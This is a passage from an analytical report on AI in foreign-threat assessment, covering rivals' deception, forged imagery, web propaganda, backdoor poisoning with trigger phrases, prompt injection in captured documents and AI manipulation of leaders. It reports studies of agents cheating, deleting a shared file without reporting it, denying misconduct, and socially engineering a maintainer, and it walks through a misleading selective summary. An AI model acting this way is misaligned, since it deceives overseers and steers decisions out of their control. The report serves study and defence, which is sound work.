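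All five models escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict, and some occasionally used nuclear weapons. The least restrained was a version of GPT-4 that had not been further trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. The others included GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. All five are now very old, so the study is more useful for its method than as a guide to current systems.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios for their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, varying the countries involved to see whether the advice changed. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B gave significantly more escalatory advice than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also often recommended less escalation and intervention when advising China or Russia than when advising the United States or Britain. All seven models came out in 2024 and are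 also out of date.

Such a difference between countries is not necessarily an error. The United States has intervened abroad more often than China in recent decades, and a model may have learned that. The difference becomes an error when the model relies on a country's reputation over the evidence in the case. For example, an American system that predicts restraint from China might give too little weight to photographs of a new missile plant.

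Newer models are not clearly more cautious. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Developers have since replaced these models as well, and a game that offers increasingly severe nuclear options may encourage players to escalate.

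All three studies measured what models do or recommend in a crisis. A model that recommends a strike too readily may still count missiles accurately, but leaders often want one report that covers both the danger and the response. To test threat assessment more directly, researchers could give a model the same photographs and intercepts under different country names, ask for the probability of a weapons programme each time, and compare any difference in its answers with how often those countries have had one.

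## When the rival misleads the system

A rival can mislead an honest system by controlling the evidence the system receives. Intelligence agencies call it denial when a government hides something real, for example by assembling missiles under a roof so that satellites cannot count them. They call it deception when a government displays something fake, such as dummy launchers parked in a field.

A rival may want to look stronger than it is, to deter an attack or to bargain from a better position. Khrushchev boasted about mass-produced missiles for both reasons, and in 1955 Soviet pilots flew the same ten bombers past twice, which made their fleet look larger. A rival may also want to look weaker, so that nobody responds before its weapon is ready, or to hide that it is breaking a treaty, as the Soviet Union did with its germ weapons. A leader can discount the estimates of an air force that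 always exaggerates, but a rival's deception can make an estimate too high or too low.

Denial can also support a bluff. In the invented missile case, guards who keep everyone away from the new hall may be hiding either rocket motors or the fact that there are none.

### Decoys and camouflage

Image-recognition programs learn from labelled pictures which shapes, shadows and textures go with an object such as a bomber. A change that would hardly hinder a person can disrupt those patterns enough for the program to miss the object.

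In August 2023 a satellite photographed Russian bombers at Engels Air Base with car tyres on their wings and fuselages. According to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, confirmed that the tyres were there to confuse missiles that identify targets by matching them against stored images. The Defense Post reported Moore as saying that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. Her remarks do not measure how well the tyres worked.

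If an agency used a program to count the bombers at Engels, the tyres on the planes might lead the agency to underestimate the Russian fleet. People could still see the planes in the satellite pictures, so an analyst who recounted a sample by hand would probably notice the error. A good dummy launcher is harder to catch because it can fool the analyst too.

### Forged images

A rival can also forge a picture of something it never built. During the Iran war in 2026, the Tehran Times, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted "before" and "after" pictures of an American radar in Qatar that an Iranian drone had supposedly destroyed. DW's *Fact check* (2026) matched the first picture to a genuine Google Earth image of an American naval base in Bahrain, with every vehicle in the same place. The second was an AI-generated version with damage added. Iran had in fact attacked the Bahrain base,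 and genuine satellite pictures showed damage there, so the fake would have seemed genuine to an analyst who checked only whether the base had been hit.

An account using the stolen logo of MizarVision, a real imagery company in Shanghai, posted fake pictures of burning oil facilities in Qatar. An AI system that cited MizarVision for these pictures would have made its claim look well sourced when it was not. Many commercial satellite companies had restricted access to their sharpest images during the war, which left fewer genuine pictures for comparison.

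Agencies with their own satellites are less exposed to such forgeries, but they also use commercial and open material, which software can help them check. *GDD* (Arndt, Dias and colleagues, 2026), a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, trained five detectors on real and AI-generated overhead images. It then tested them on images from sources used in training and from cameras, collections and AI generators that were not. Guessing would score about 50 percent.

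| Detector | Familiar real sources and generators | New generators | New real sources and new generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 85% | 82% |
| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 85% | 79% |
| UnivFD | 65% | 63% | 70% |
| Co-Spy | 95% | 86% | 69% |

The last column comes closest to the situation of an agency whose rival has built its own image generator. In that column, the best detector missed 28 percent of the forgeries and wrongly flagged 7 percent of the real pictures. If an analyst initially thinks a picture has a 10 percent chance of being forged, a flag from this detector raises that chance to about 53 percent, and a pass lowers it to about 3 percent. Co-Spy wrongly flagged 46 percent of the real pictures from new sources, so an agency that relied on it might reject genuine images from a new satellite.

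More training images do not necessarily solve the problem. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) used about 134,000 images from two older collections to train and test its detectors. When Arndt and colleagues trained their own five detectors on each of those collections, average accuracy on images from other collections was only 60 percent for one and 64 percent for the other. They also tested software that locates altered parts of a picture. Objects copied from elsewhere in the same picture were among the hardest alterations to locate. A forger could use this method to make three launchers look like six.

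### Text planted on the web

A rival can publish false text in the hope that language models will train on it or find it in a web search. Researchers have studied this mostly through the Pravda network, a group of websites linked to the Kremlin. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of their answers.

A study run the next month, *LLMs grooming or data voids*, found a much lower rate. Its researchers repeatedly asked four chatbots 13 questions, from Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Five percent supported a false claim, and 8 percent cited a Pravda site. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for counting some answers in which the chatbot had identified the claim as disinformation.

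NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (July 2026) reports a newer audit, which covered 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or by groups aligned with them. NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots a neutral question and a leading question about each story. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and they let a false story pass unchallenged less often than search engines did. The failure rate of about a quarter does not show that chatbots have got worse since the 5 percent result, because the two audits used different questions and NPR counted muddled answers as failures.

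A chatbot can cite a propaganda site in order to dispute it, so a high citation rate does not by itself show that the chatbot was misled. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, found that major AI platforms usually cited propaganda aligned with America's adversaries when asked about international conflicts. But in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, only 4 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites used them to support a false claim.

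That study attributed the Pravda citations more to "data voids", topics on which reliable information is scarce, than to deliberate manipulation. Nearly all the citations came in answers to narrow questions, such as ones about alleged biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. This is fairly reassuring for someone asking a chatbot about the news, but much less so for an intelligence agency, because few outsiders write about a secret weapons plant and the rival may control most of what is published.

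A rival can also create a data void by inventing a story so specific that nobody else has written about it. Lawfare describes false stories about corruption that named luxury properties, including a hotel and casino in Cyprus. Several chatbots repeated the stories as fact and cited Russian propaganda sites.

### Corrupted training data

An attacker may need little text to corrupt a model during training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, describes experiments on 72 models trained from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the internal settings that training adjusts. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

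The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would have made large models much harder to corrupt.

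The corrupted models wrote gibberish when their input contained the trigger phrase and behaved normally otherwise. In further experiments, a trigger made one model switch from English to German. The researchers also corrupted a later stage of training in other models, so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests. None of the experiments taught a model a false fact or biased its estimates. The researchers did not test whether corruption from the first stage of training would survive the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant. More training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching trigger.

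Such an attack is hard to find because the system behaves normally in any test that doesn't include the trigger. In principle, a rival could make the system give a low estimate whenever the name of a missile plant appears. Souly and colleagues did not show that this is possible, and they warn that more complex behaviour might require more documents.

State media can slant a model without any trigger. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that about 1.6 percent of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open collection of training text, closely matched articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. The share reached 24 percent among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions. They then gave Llama 2 13B, a model released in 2023, extra training on state-scripted news. After 6,400 articles,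 its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time.

Waight and colleagues believe that this influence on commercial models has so far been indirect and unintentional, but that governments might now pursue it deliberately. They measured favourable opinions, and a model that gives favourable answers about a government's institutions may still count its missiles correctly. The greater risk is to judgements about intentions, where a system has less physical evidence and depends more on written sources.

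Developers can filter their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how one team screened out Russian state propaganda by topic as well as by official lists of restricted websites. A list of websites would not be enough on its own. In the Chinese case, other people had copied the text across the web, so only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site.

### Instructions hidden in documents

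A language model receives its user's request and the documents it must read as one stream of text, so it may follow an instruction that appears in a document. For example, a captured file might contain text, hidden from human readers, that instructs any AI system to describe a military plant as civilian. Engineers call planting such instructions prompt injection.

Most planted evidence has to be believable, but a hidden instruction does not, because it bypasses the system's weighing of the evidence. AI agents are especially exposed because they choose which files to open next, so an instruction in one document can steer the rest of the search. Palmieri and colleagues noted a lack of tests under hostile conditions, so it is hard to say how often this would work against an intelligence agency.

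### The August 2026 warning, and AI as a detector

Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, warned in August 2026 that simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* reports that he described AI pranks by his staff, which outsiders probably could not have recognised as fake. He also said the government was working to protect its data from attacks by AI agents. A rival that altered records already in an agency's archive could avoid the checks that analysts apply to new material.

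Bradley was giving a commander's judgement, which is weaker evidence than a measured rate of successful deceptions. But the loss of confidence he described could help a rival even if analysts caught every forgery. A government that wants to look weak could claim that a genuine photograph of its missiles was fake, and a leader who had seen many fakes might believe the claim.

In the same speech, Bradley said AI had sped up intelligence, which made possible missions such as the rescue of a downed F-15 pilot in April. *Anchoring Intelligence* (Krohley, 2025) argues that fake material will soon overwhelm people working alone, so the military needs both AI to detect it and people who observe events first-hand.

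AI tools have already caught some forgeries. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* reports that Google's SynthID tool found a digital watermark in the fake radar picture, which showed that Google's AI had produced at least part of it. This check works only if the forger's software adds a watermark, and a government with its own image generator can leave it out. Chatbots can also trace claims to their origin. In NPR's audit, ChatGPT wrote that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. An AI system could trace every claim in a long report this way, which few analysts have time to do.

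*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) found that a 30-minute course helped analysts tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. A rival can still run its forgeries through any published detection software and release only those that pass.

### Why staged evidence is harder to catch than a mistake

A rival that stages a programme can supply all the signs of a real one and make them agree. Ordinary errors, by contrast, tend to conflict with other evidence. If a translator mistakes trial castings for series production, an analyst who looks for propellant orders or tenders for railway wagons and finds none has a reason to recheck the translation.

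Suppose an agency looks for several signs of a missile programme. Each sign has a 60 percent chance of appearing if the programme is real and a 20 percent chance if it is not, independently of the others. Before the agency looks, the chance that the programme is real is 10 percent. The last column of the table also assumes a 5 percent chance that a rival without a programme would stage every sign.

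| Signs found | Probability of a programme, if staging is impossible | With a 5% chance of staging |
|---|---|---|
| 2 out of 2 | 50% | 31% |
| 4 out of 4 | 90% | 22% |
| 6 out of 6 | 99% | 9% |

The invented warning rested on four signs: an engineer's story, a new hall, an intercepted order and a public tender. If the rival could not have staged them, four agreeing signs make the programme 90 percent likely, but a small chance of staging reduces that to 22 percent. With six signs, agreement is no longer evidence of a programme, because a real programme would show all six only about 5 percent of the time, roughly as often as a rival without one would stage them.

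The most promising remedy is to collect fresh evidence by a route the rival does not know about, because a rival can stage only the signs it expects someone to look for. Asking a second AI system does not help if it reads the same planted documents. A leader also cannot distrust evidence just because it fits together, since real programmes leave consistent signs too, and someone who assumes that every sign is staged can never be convinced. To judge how likely staging is, a leader needs separate evidence, such as whether the rival knew that its telephone line was tapped or when satellites would pass over the plant.

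## When a system manipulates the leader

New evidence can reveal that a missile programme is faked, but only if the AI system includes that evidence in its report. A system that is manipulating the leader towards a particular decision may leave it out.

### What counts as manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion. Someone who persuades rationally is open about the goal and offers facts and reasons that the listener can examine. A manipulator bypasses or weakens the listener's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is only one form of manipulation.

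A mistaken system can give the leader the same false warning as a manipulative one, but the two should respond differently to correction. If an analyst shows that "serial work" meant trial castings, an honest system lowers its estimate, while a manipulative one offers another argument for the same decision. Errors that all lean one way are a reason to suspect manipulation, but they don't prove it, because biased training data can also cause them.

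Manipulation also differs from open advocacy. An air force general who asks for more interceptors has an obvious interest, and the leader can allow for it, as the receiver does in Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk. A manipulative system presents its case as a neutral assessment, so the leader has no known bias to correct for.

A sycophantic system adapts its assessment to the reader's wishes, so it would alarm a leader who already feared the rival and reassure one who did not. A manipulative system aimed at getting the interceptors built would try to alarm both leaders, though it might also flatter them.

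### Where the aim could come from

In training, a system may acquire an aim that its developers never intended. Suppose a developer trains a model on officials' ratings of its reports, and officials give higher ratings to reports that lead to action. The model may learn to make threats sound urgent. A more capable system might secretly pursue a long-term aim, such as gaining more computing power.

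A developer or an insider could also hide a loyalty or an instruction in the system. An engineer with shares in a missile-defence company might train it to favour interceptors, perhaps only when a certain phrase appears. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report distinguishes between harmful aims that emerge naturally and those that people or AI models deliberately engineer.

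Officials who use the system can steer it as well. They can choose which documents it reads, tell it to look only for signs of production, or keep asking until they get the answer they want. Language models often answer the same question differently each time. If the model concludes in one run out of five that production is likely, an official who runs it ten times has an 89 percent chance of getting at least one such report, and can send the leader only that one. Testing the system for hidden aims would not reveal this, because the system may have answered honestly every time. A record of all ten runs would show that the official had left out the others.

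### How a true report can mislead

Suppose the system has six new pieces of evidence about the invented missile plant. As before, it starts from a 30 percent chance of series production, the rate for comparable new halls. The table gives a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer reports second-hand that "serial work" has begun | 2 | Yes |
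| The plant has placed its first propellant order in two years | 2 | Yes |
| A motor test in November succeeded | 1.5 | Yes |
| Pictures from 11 days show no motors leaving | 0.5 | No |
| An accountant at the plant says the budget covers only trial castings | 0.5 | No |
| The plant has not added a night shift | 0.5 | No |

The leader receives this summary:

> A source reports that the plant has begun serial work on motors for a new missile. Imagery confirms that the new hall is complete. The plant recently placed its first order for propellant ingredients in two years, and a motor test in November succeeded. We cannot rule out deployment by the end of 2028.

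Every sentence in the summary is true, but it includes only three of the six pieces of evidence. If the pieces are independent, those three raise the probability of production from 30 to 72 percent, which US agencies would call "likely". All six together lower it from 30 to 24 percent, or "unlikely".

The order of the sentences adds to the effect, because "Imagery confirms" follows the engineer's claim and a hurried reader may think the pictures support it. The pictures show only that the hall exists, which the starting figure already took into account. The last sentence gives no probability and would be true of almost any weapon a rival might build.

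The system could also deliver the summary an hour before a budget meeting and the accountant's report a week later. Or it could exaggerate its confidence slightly, writing "likely" whenever its estimate was 53 or 54 percent, just below the 55 percent the word requires. An analyst who caught one case would probably take it for rounding.

Web designers use similar methods to sell subscriptions. *Explaining dark pattern* (Rijo, 2026) describes interfaces whose structure manipulates people into choices they did not intend, even when the prices are accurate and the disclosures are present.

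### The argument for concern

The case for worrying about a manipulative system has four premises, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. A system that writes threat assessments could have an aim of its own, or one that somebody had hidden in it.
2. An inflated foreign threat would serve that aim by winning the system resources, speed or fewer restraints.
3. Leaders could not easily tell that the threat was inflated.
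4. Nothing else would stop the system.

If a leader gives the first premise a 20 percent chance, the second 50 percent and the last two 70 percent each, the chance that all four hold is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 5 percent. These numbers are invented, but in the earlier example a 5 percent chance of a dishonest warning was enough to rule out bombing the plant, though not enough to rule out ordering parts for interceptors. A leader can therefore think the argument is probably wrong and still have reason to take it seriously before taking an irreversible step.

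### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed story about how AI might develop over the following years. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese one, DeepCent. By autumn 2027 OpenBrain's researchers suspect that their best system, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using it, and the story has a different ending for each choice.

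In the "race" ending, the committee votes to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Senior officials come to rely on Agent-5's advice. In 2028 it convinces the American military that China is using DeepCent's models to build "terrifying new weapons", including drones, hypersonic missiles and the means for an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. Agent-5 promises weapons that can resist them. The generals put aside their discomfort about removing humans from decisions and speed up Agent-5's deployment. The Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing.

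The story never calls the warning false or describes the evidence that Agent-5 shows the generals. By 2029 both countries have large new arsenals, so each side's warning has come true, at least partly because both sides acted on the warnings. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart had already agreed to support each other's interests against humans. Agent-5 wanted the build-up for its own reasons, so its warning could be accurate and still manipulative. Checking the warning against activity at Chinese factories would not have revealed the manipulation.

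In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, and researchers replace it with safer systems. In February 2028 the president asks one of them, Safer-3, for advice on China. It offers three strategies: do nothing and "get outraced by China", race hard, or make a deal. It warns that racing could lead to war, possibly nuclear. The president chooses to race, and DeepCent's system makes similar arguments in China. Nothing in the story suggests Safer-3 is manipulating the president, although a critic could object that it describes the first option by its worst result.

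An arms build-up therefore follows in both endings, on the advice of a hostile system in one and an apparently honest system in the other. A leader cannot identify a manipulative system from the direction of its advice alone.

The slowdown ending also touches on the other two origins of manipulation. A few people with power over OpenBrain's systems consider taking control through "secret loyalties", which would make the systems appear to obey the government while working for a small group. Nobody tries it, partly because researchers can now read much of the systems' reasoning. Later, a superhuman system is released to the public with undisclosed instructions to improve people's feelings about AI.

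Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that "much of this is guesswork". The story shows how the four premises could fit together, but it is not evidence that any of them is true.

### Evidence about the systems' aims

Tests of cheating give some evidence about the first premise because researchers do not ask the models to cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

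| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The Claude and Grok figures come from a Ukrainian news story, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). All the rates are averages over 25 scenarios.

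These rates measure an inclination to take shortcuts. An agent that deletes someone else's file to finish a job has not shown that it would try to persuade a government to arm. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the view that cheating on small tasks is a sign of worse behaviour when more is at stake. There is some evidence for this view. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

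The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also measured cheating, which it defined as going outside a task's permitted scope or breaking an explicit rule. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported in July that all five models tested had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, although the institute had told none of them to, and that most would not admit it when asked. A leader who asks a system whether it has slanted a report should therefore give little weight to a denial.

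An incident in the institute's own testing comes closer to manipulation. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that went beyond its permitted task that summer while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge. Among other things, it used social engineering to try to manipulate the human maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported on a British evaluation, possibly the same one, in which agents took unauthorised actions online.

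The model that approached the maintainer was trying to finish a task that people had given it. Its behaviour is weak evidence that today's systems want power or resources for themselves, but much better evidence that a system will sometimes try to mislead a person when doing so would help it reach an assigned goal. A model that developers had rewarded for prompting action could therefore inflate a threat without having any larger plan.

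Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro the hidden goal of changing people's views on public policy. When they told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3 percent of its replies contained at least one. When they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone, 8.8 percent still did. The result shows some inclination to manipulate in pursuit of a goal, but the goal came from the researchers.

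### Would an inflated threat serve the system?

History supports the second premise for people, since the US Air Force stood to gain from claims of a bomber gap and a missile gap. An AI system whose goals included more computing power or wider access to military networks might gain from similar claims. The Pentagon's January 2026 memorandum already ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment, and an alarming report about a rival's AI weapons would strengthen the case for that ranking.

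But alarming leaders could also harm the system's interests. They might tighten security, demand a second opinion or start a war in which the rival destroys data centres. A system secretly loyal to the rival would have reason to understate the threat, and one that aimed only to finish its current task might gain nothing either way. The premise that alarm benefits the system is therefore plausible for some aims and false for others, and no experiment has tested it directly.

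### Could leaders tell?

Experiments show that AI can change people's minds, which bears on the third premise. The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), covers three experiments with 76,977 participants, in which 19 models argued about 707 political issues. Extra training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 percent. These gains are relative, so a model that had moved opinion by 6 points on a 100-point scale would move it by about 9 after a 51 percent gain.

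The models persuaded people largely by quickly producing a lot of information. Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive made them less accurate. Checking the facts would therefore help a leader catch some of the manipulation, but not manipulation by a system that selected only true claims.

AISI, whose studies of AI influence have involved more than 80,000 people, reports that AI can now be more persuasive than human experts in short written conversations. This does not mean that AI is inclined to manipulate people. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), for example, the researchers instructed the models to get participants to sign real British petitions without revealing that aim, so the study cannot show whether a model would hide its purpose without being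 told to.

The Google DeepMind study measured decisions as well as opinions. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India for tests on public policy, investment and health. About a third read one-sided information cards, and the rest talked to the model, which had a hidden goal. Participants could then act on their views, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

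On public policy, the model strengthened people's views and won petition signatures more often than the cards did. It did about equally well whether or not it was instructed to manipulate people. It was most effective on investment and least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. Results also differed between countries, so they can't be used to estimate how often a model would succeed in manipulating a minister who is reading about missiles.

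People's views tended to change less when replies appealed to fear or guilt. These correlations are exploratory, but they suggest that a leader should not take a calm tone as a sign of honesty. The study also counted only eight kinds of manipulative tactic, and leaving out contrary evidence was not one of them, so it probably would not have counted the true but misleading summary of the missile plant as manipulative.

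In 2024, Anthropic tested a situation closer to a leader's. People had to make a business decision based on more documents than they had time to read. They had help from an AI assistant that was secretly instructed to steer them towards the wrong choice. Aggressive assistants misled more people but also aroused more suspicion, so the models of the time had some ability to mislead but could not easily do so unnoticed. Today's models are far more capable. Anthropic also told the assistants to mislead, so the test did not show whether they would do so without instructions.

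Unlike the ordinary people in these experiments, leaders have advisers. But the participants could check a claim about immigration or taxes against what they already knew, while a leader usually knows only what is in the reports about a secret plant.

### What else might stop it?

The system's developer might find the problem first. Anthropic publishes risk reports on how its models could cause a catastrophe. SOFX's *Anthropic safety report finds AI model assisted chemical weapon development in testing* lists the eight routes in the company's February 2026 sabotage report, one of which is manipulation of government decision-making. The August report, which covers Mythos 5 and an unnamed second model, also lists eight routes, the last of which concerns harm through major governments.

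These reports show that Anthropic, a leading developer, considers the danger worth assessing, but not that it has caught a model trying to manipulate a government. Its assessment in the February report relied partly on monitoring, on the model's limited ability to reason in ways people could not read, and on its limited opportunity to collude with other copies of itself. Anthropic also asked whether sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests, could have distorted that assessment. Newer models may not have the same limits, and Anthropic is judging its own product. A developer may also see much less of what its model does on a classified network.

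Other agencies, inspectors or a sceptical leader could stop a manipulated report, but such checks have a mixed record. Eisenhower resisted claims of bomber and missile gaps, but inspectors' findings did not prevent the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. The fourth premise is therefore too strong as a general claim. It is most plausible when a government is in a hurry, few people can see the evidence, and the same system writes and checks the report.

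### Objections and replies

No public evidence shows that an AI system has inflated a foreign threat to manipulate a government. The false report about the Chinese ship was most likely a mistake. In everyday use, AI's influence on people's personal decisions is helpful in the vast majority of cases, according to Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns*.

The lack of a known case is a good reason to assign manipulation a low probability. It would be stronger evidence if governments had used such systems for decades and looked carefully for manipulation. The CIA disclosed its first AI-generated intelligence report only in April 2026, and a successful manipulation would look like an ordinary warning. But treating the absence of cases as a sign of skilful manipulation repeats the mistake Team B made about Soviet anti-submarine systems.

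Sceptics can also point out that models differ widely, so a government can buy a good one. Cheating rates in Gray Swan's test ranged from under 1 percent to over 60 percent. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues compared how ten models treated users in 48,540 simulated conversations. The best and worst models differed by 38.6 percentage points in avoiding harmful behaviour, but by only 15.9 points in being helpful.

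This is a strong reason to choose a model carefully, and it suggests that developers can reduce bad behaviour. But the rankings in that study changed with the benchmark and the user's age. Gray Swan scores Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6 percent for cheating and 30.7 percent for dark patterns, so a low score on one kind of misconduct may not mean a low score on another. A good ranking is also little evidence of whether an insider has hidden loyalties in the model, and no evidence of whether an official has run it ten times.

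People have inflated threats for decades without AI. A leader who rejected every AI report would still depend on agencies with budgets to defend. An AI system has no pension, promotion or preferred weapons programme to protect, so it might well be less biased than the office it replaces. The fair comparison is between the AI's report and the one that officials would have written.

Human agencies have different interests, so their disagreements sometimes expose an exaggeration. In 1960 the US Air Force's estimate of how many missiles the Soviets would have the following year was four times that of the Army and Navy. Both estimates were too high, but the gap between them was a sign that the evidence was weak. If all three services had used the same manipulative model, they might have agreed on the highest figure.

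## How leaders and analysts treat AI advice

The harm a bad AI report does depends partly on its readers, who can err in two opposite ways. Automation bias, or trusting a machine more than its record justifies, can lead a person to act on a wrong answer, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is sound.

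Both deferring to automated systems and rejecting their output have contributed to deaths in war. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Patriot missile batteries misidentified friendly aircraft, and their operators usually defaulted to the automated settings. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

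### Identifying aircraft with AI advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each pictured plane belonged to their own country or an adversary. They did five practice rounds and then ten real ones, in which part of the plane was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

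In most rounds, participants gave an answer and then received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The suggestion was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers 20 percent of the time after AI advice. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. So an official who has used a chatbot for a few weeks may defer to it more readily than one who has never tried it. The 16 percent figure is the least certain, because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Some of the AI's suggestions were right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake.

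Those participants were members of the public. In May 2025 Kahn and her co-authors gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the plane to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjustment for differences such as skill in the practice rounds. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made little difference to how often the public did.

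Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of these rounds, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. This comparison is doubtful because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would count as having rejected the advice. An AI gave the advice in four of the nine versions of each round, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each should have produced about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516, close to that total.

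Applying any of these results to a defence minister is an extrapolation. Kahn and her co-authors studied cadets, who are students. They call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and they list mid-career and senior officers among the groups that researchers still need to test. The German experiment with 29 serving soldiers measured whether an AI tool improved their work, not whether they would follow the tool when it was wrong.

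### Accepting wrong answers

Assessing a threat takes more reasoning than identifying a plane, which takes seconds. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied reasoning in three experiments with 1,372 people at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, using an adapted test whose questions have tempting wrong answers. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

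In one experiment, some participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. They consulted it on more than half of the questions. Compared with people who had no chatbot, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. The Evidence-Based Investor reports that participants accepted 73 percent of its wrong answers, while The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’ to describe what happens when people let* gives 80 percent. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence by 11.7 percentage points, although about half of its answers were wrong.

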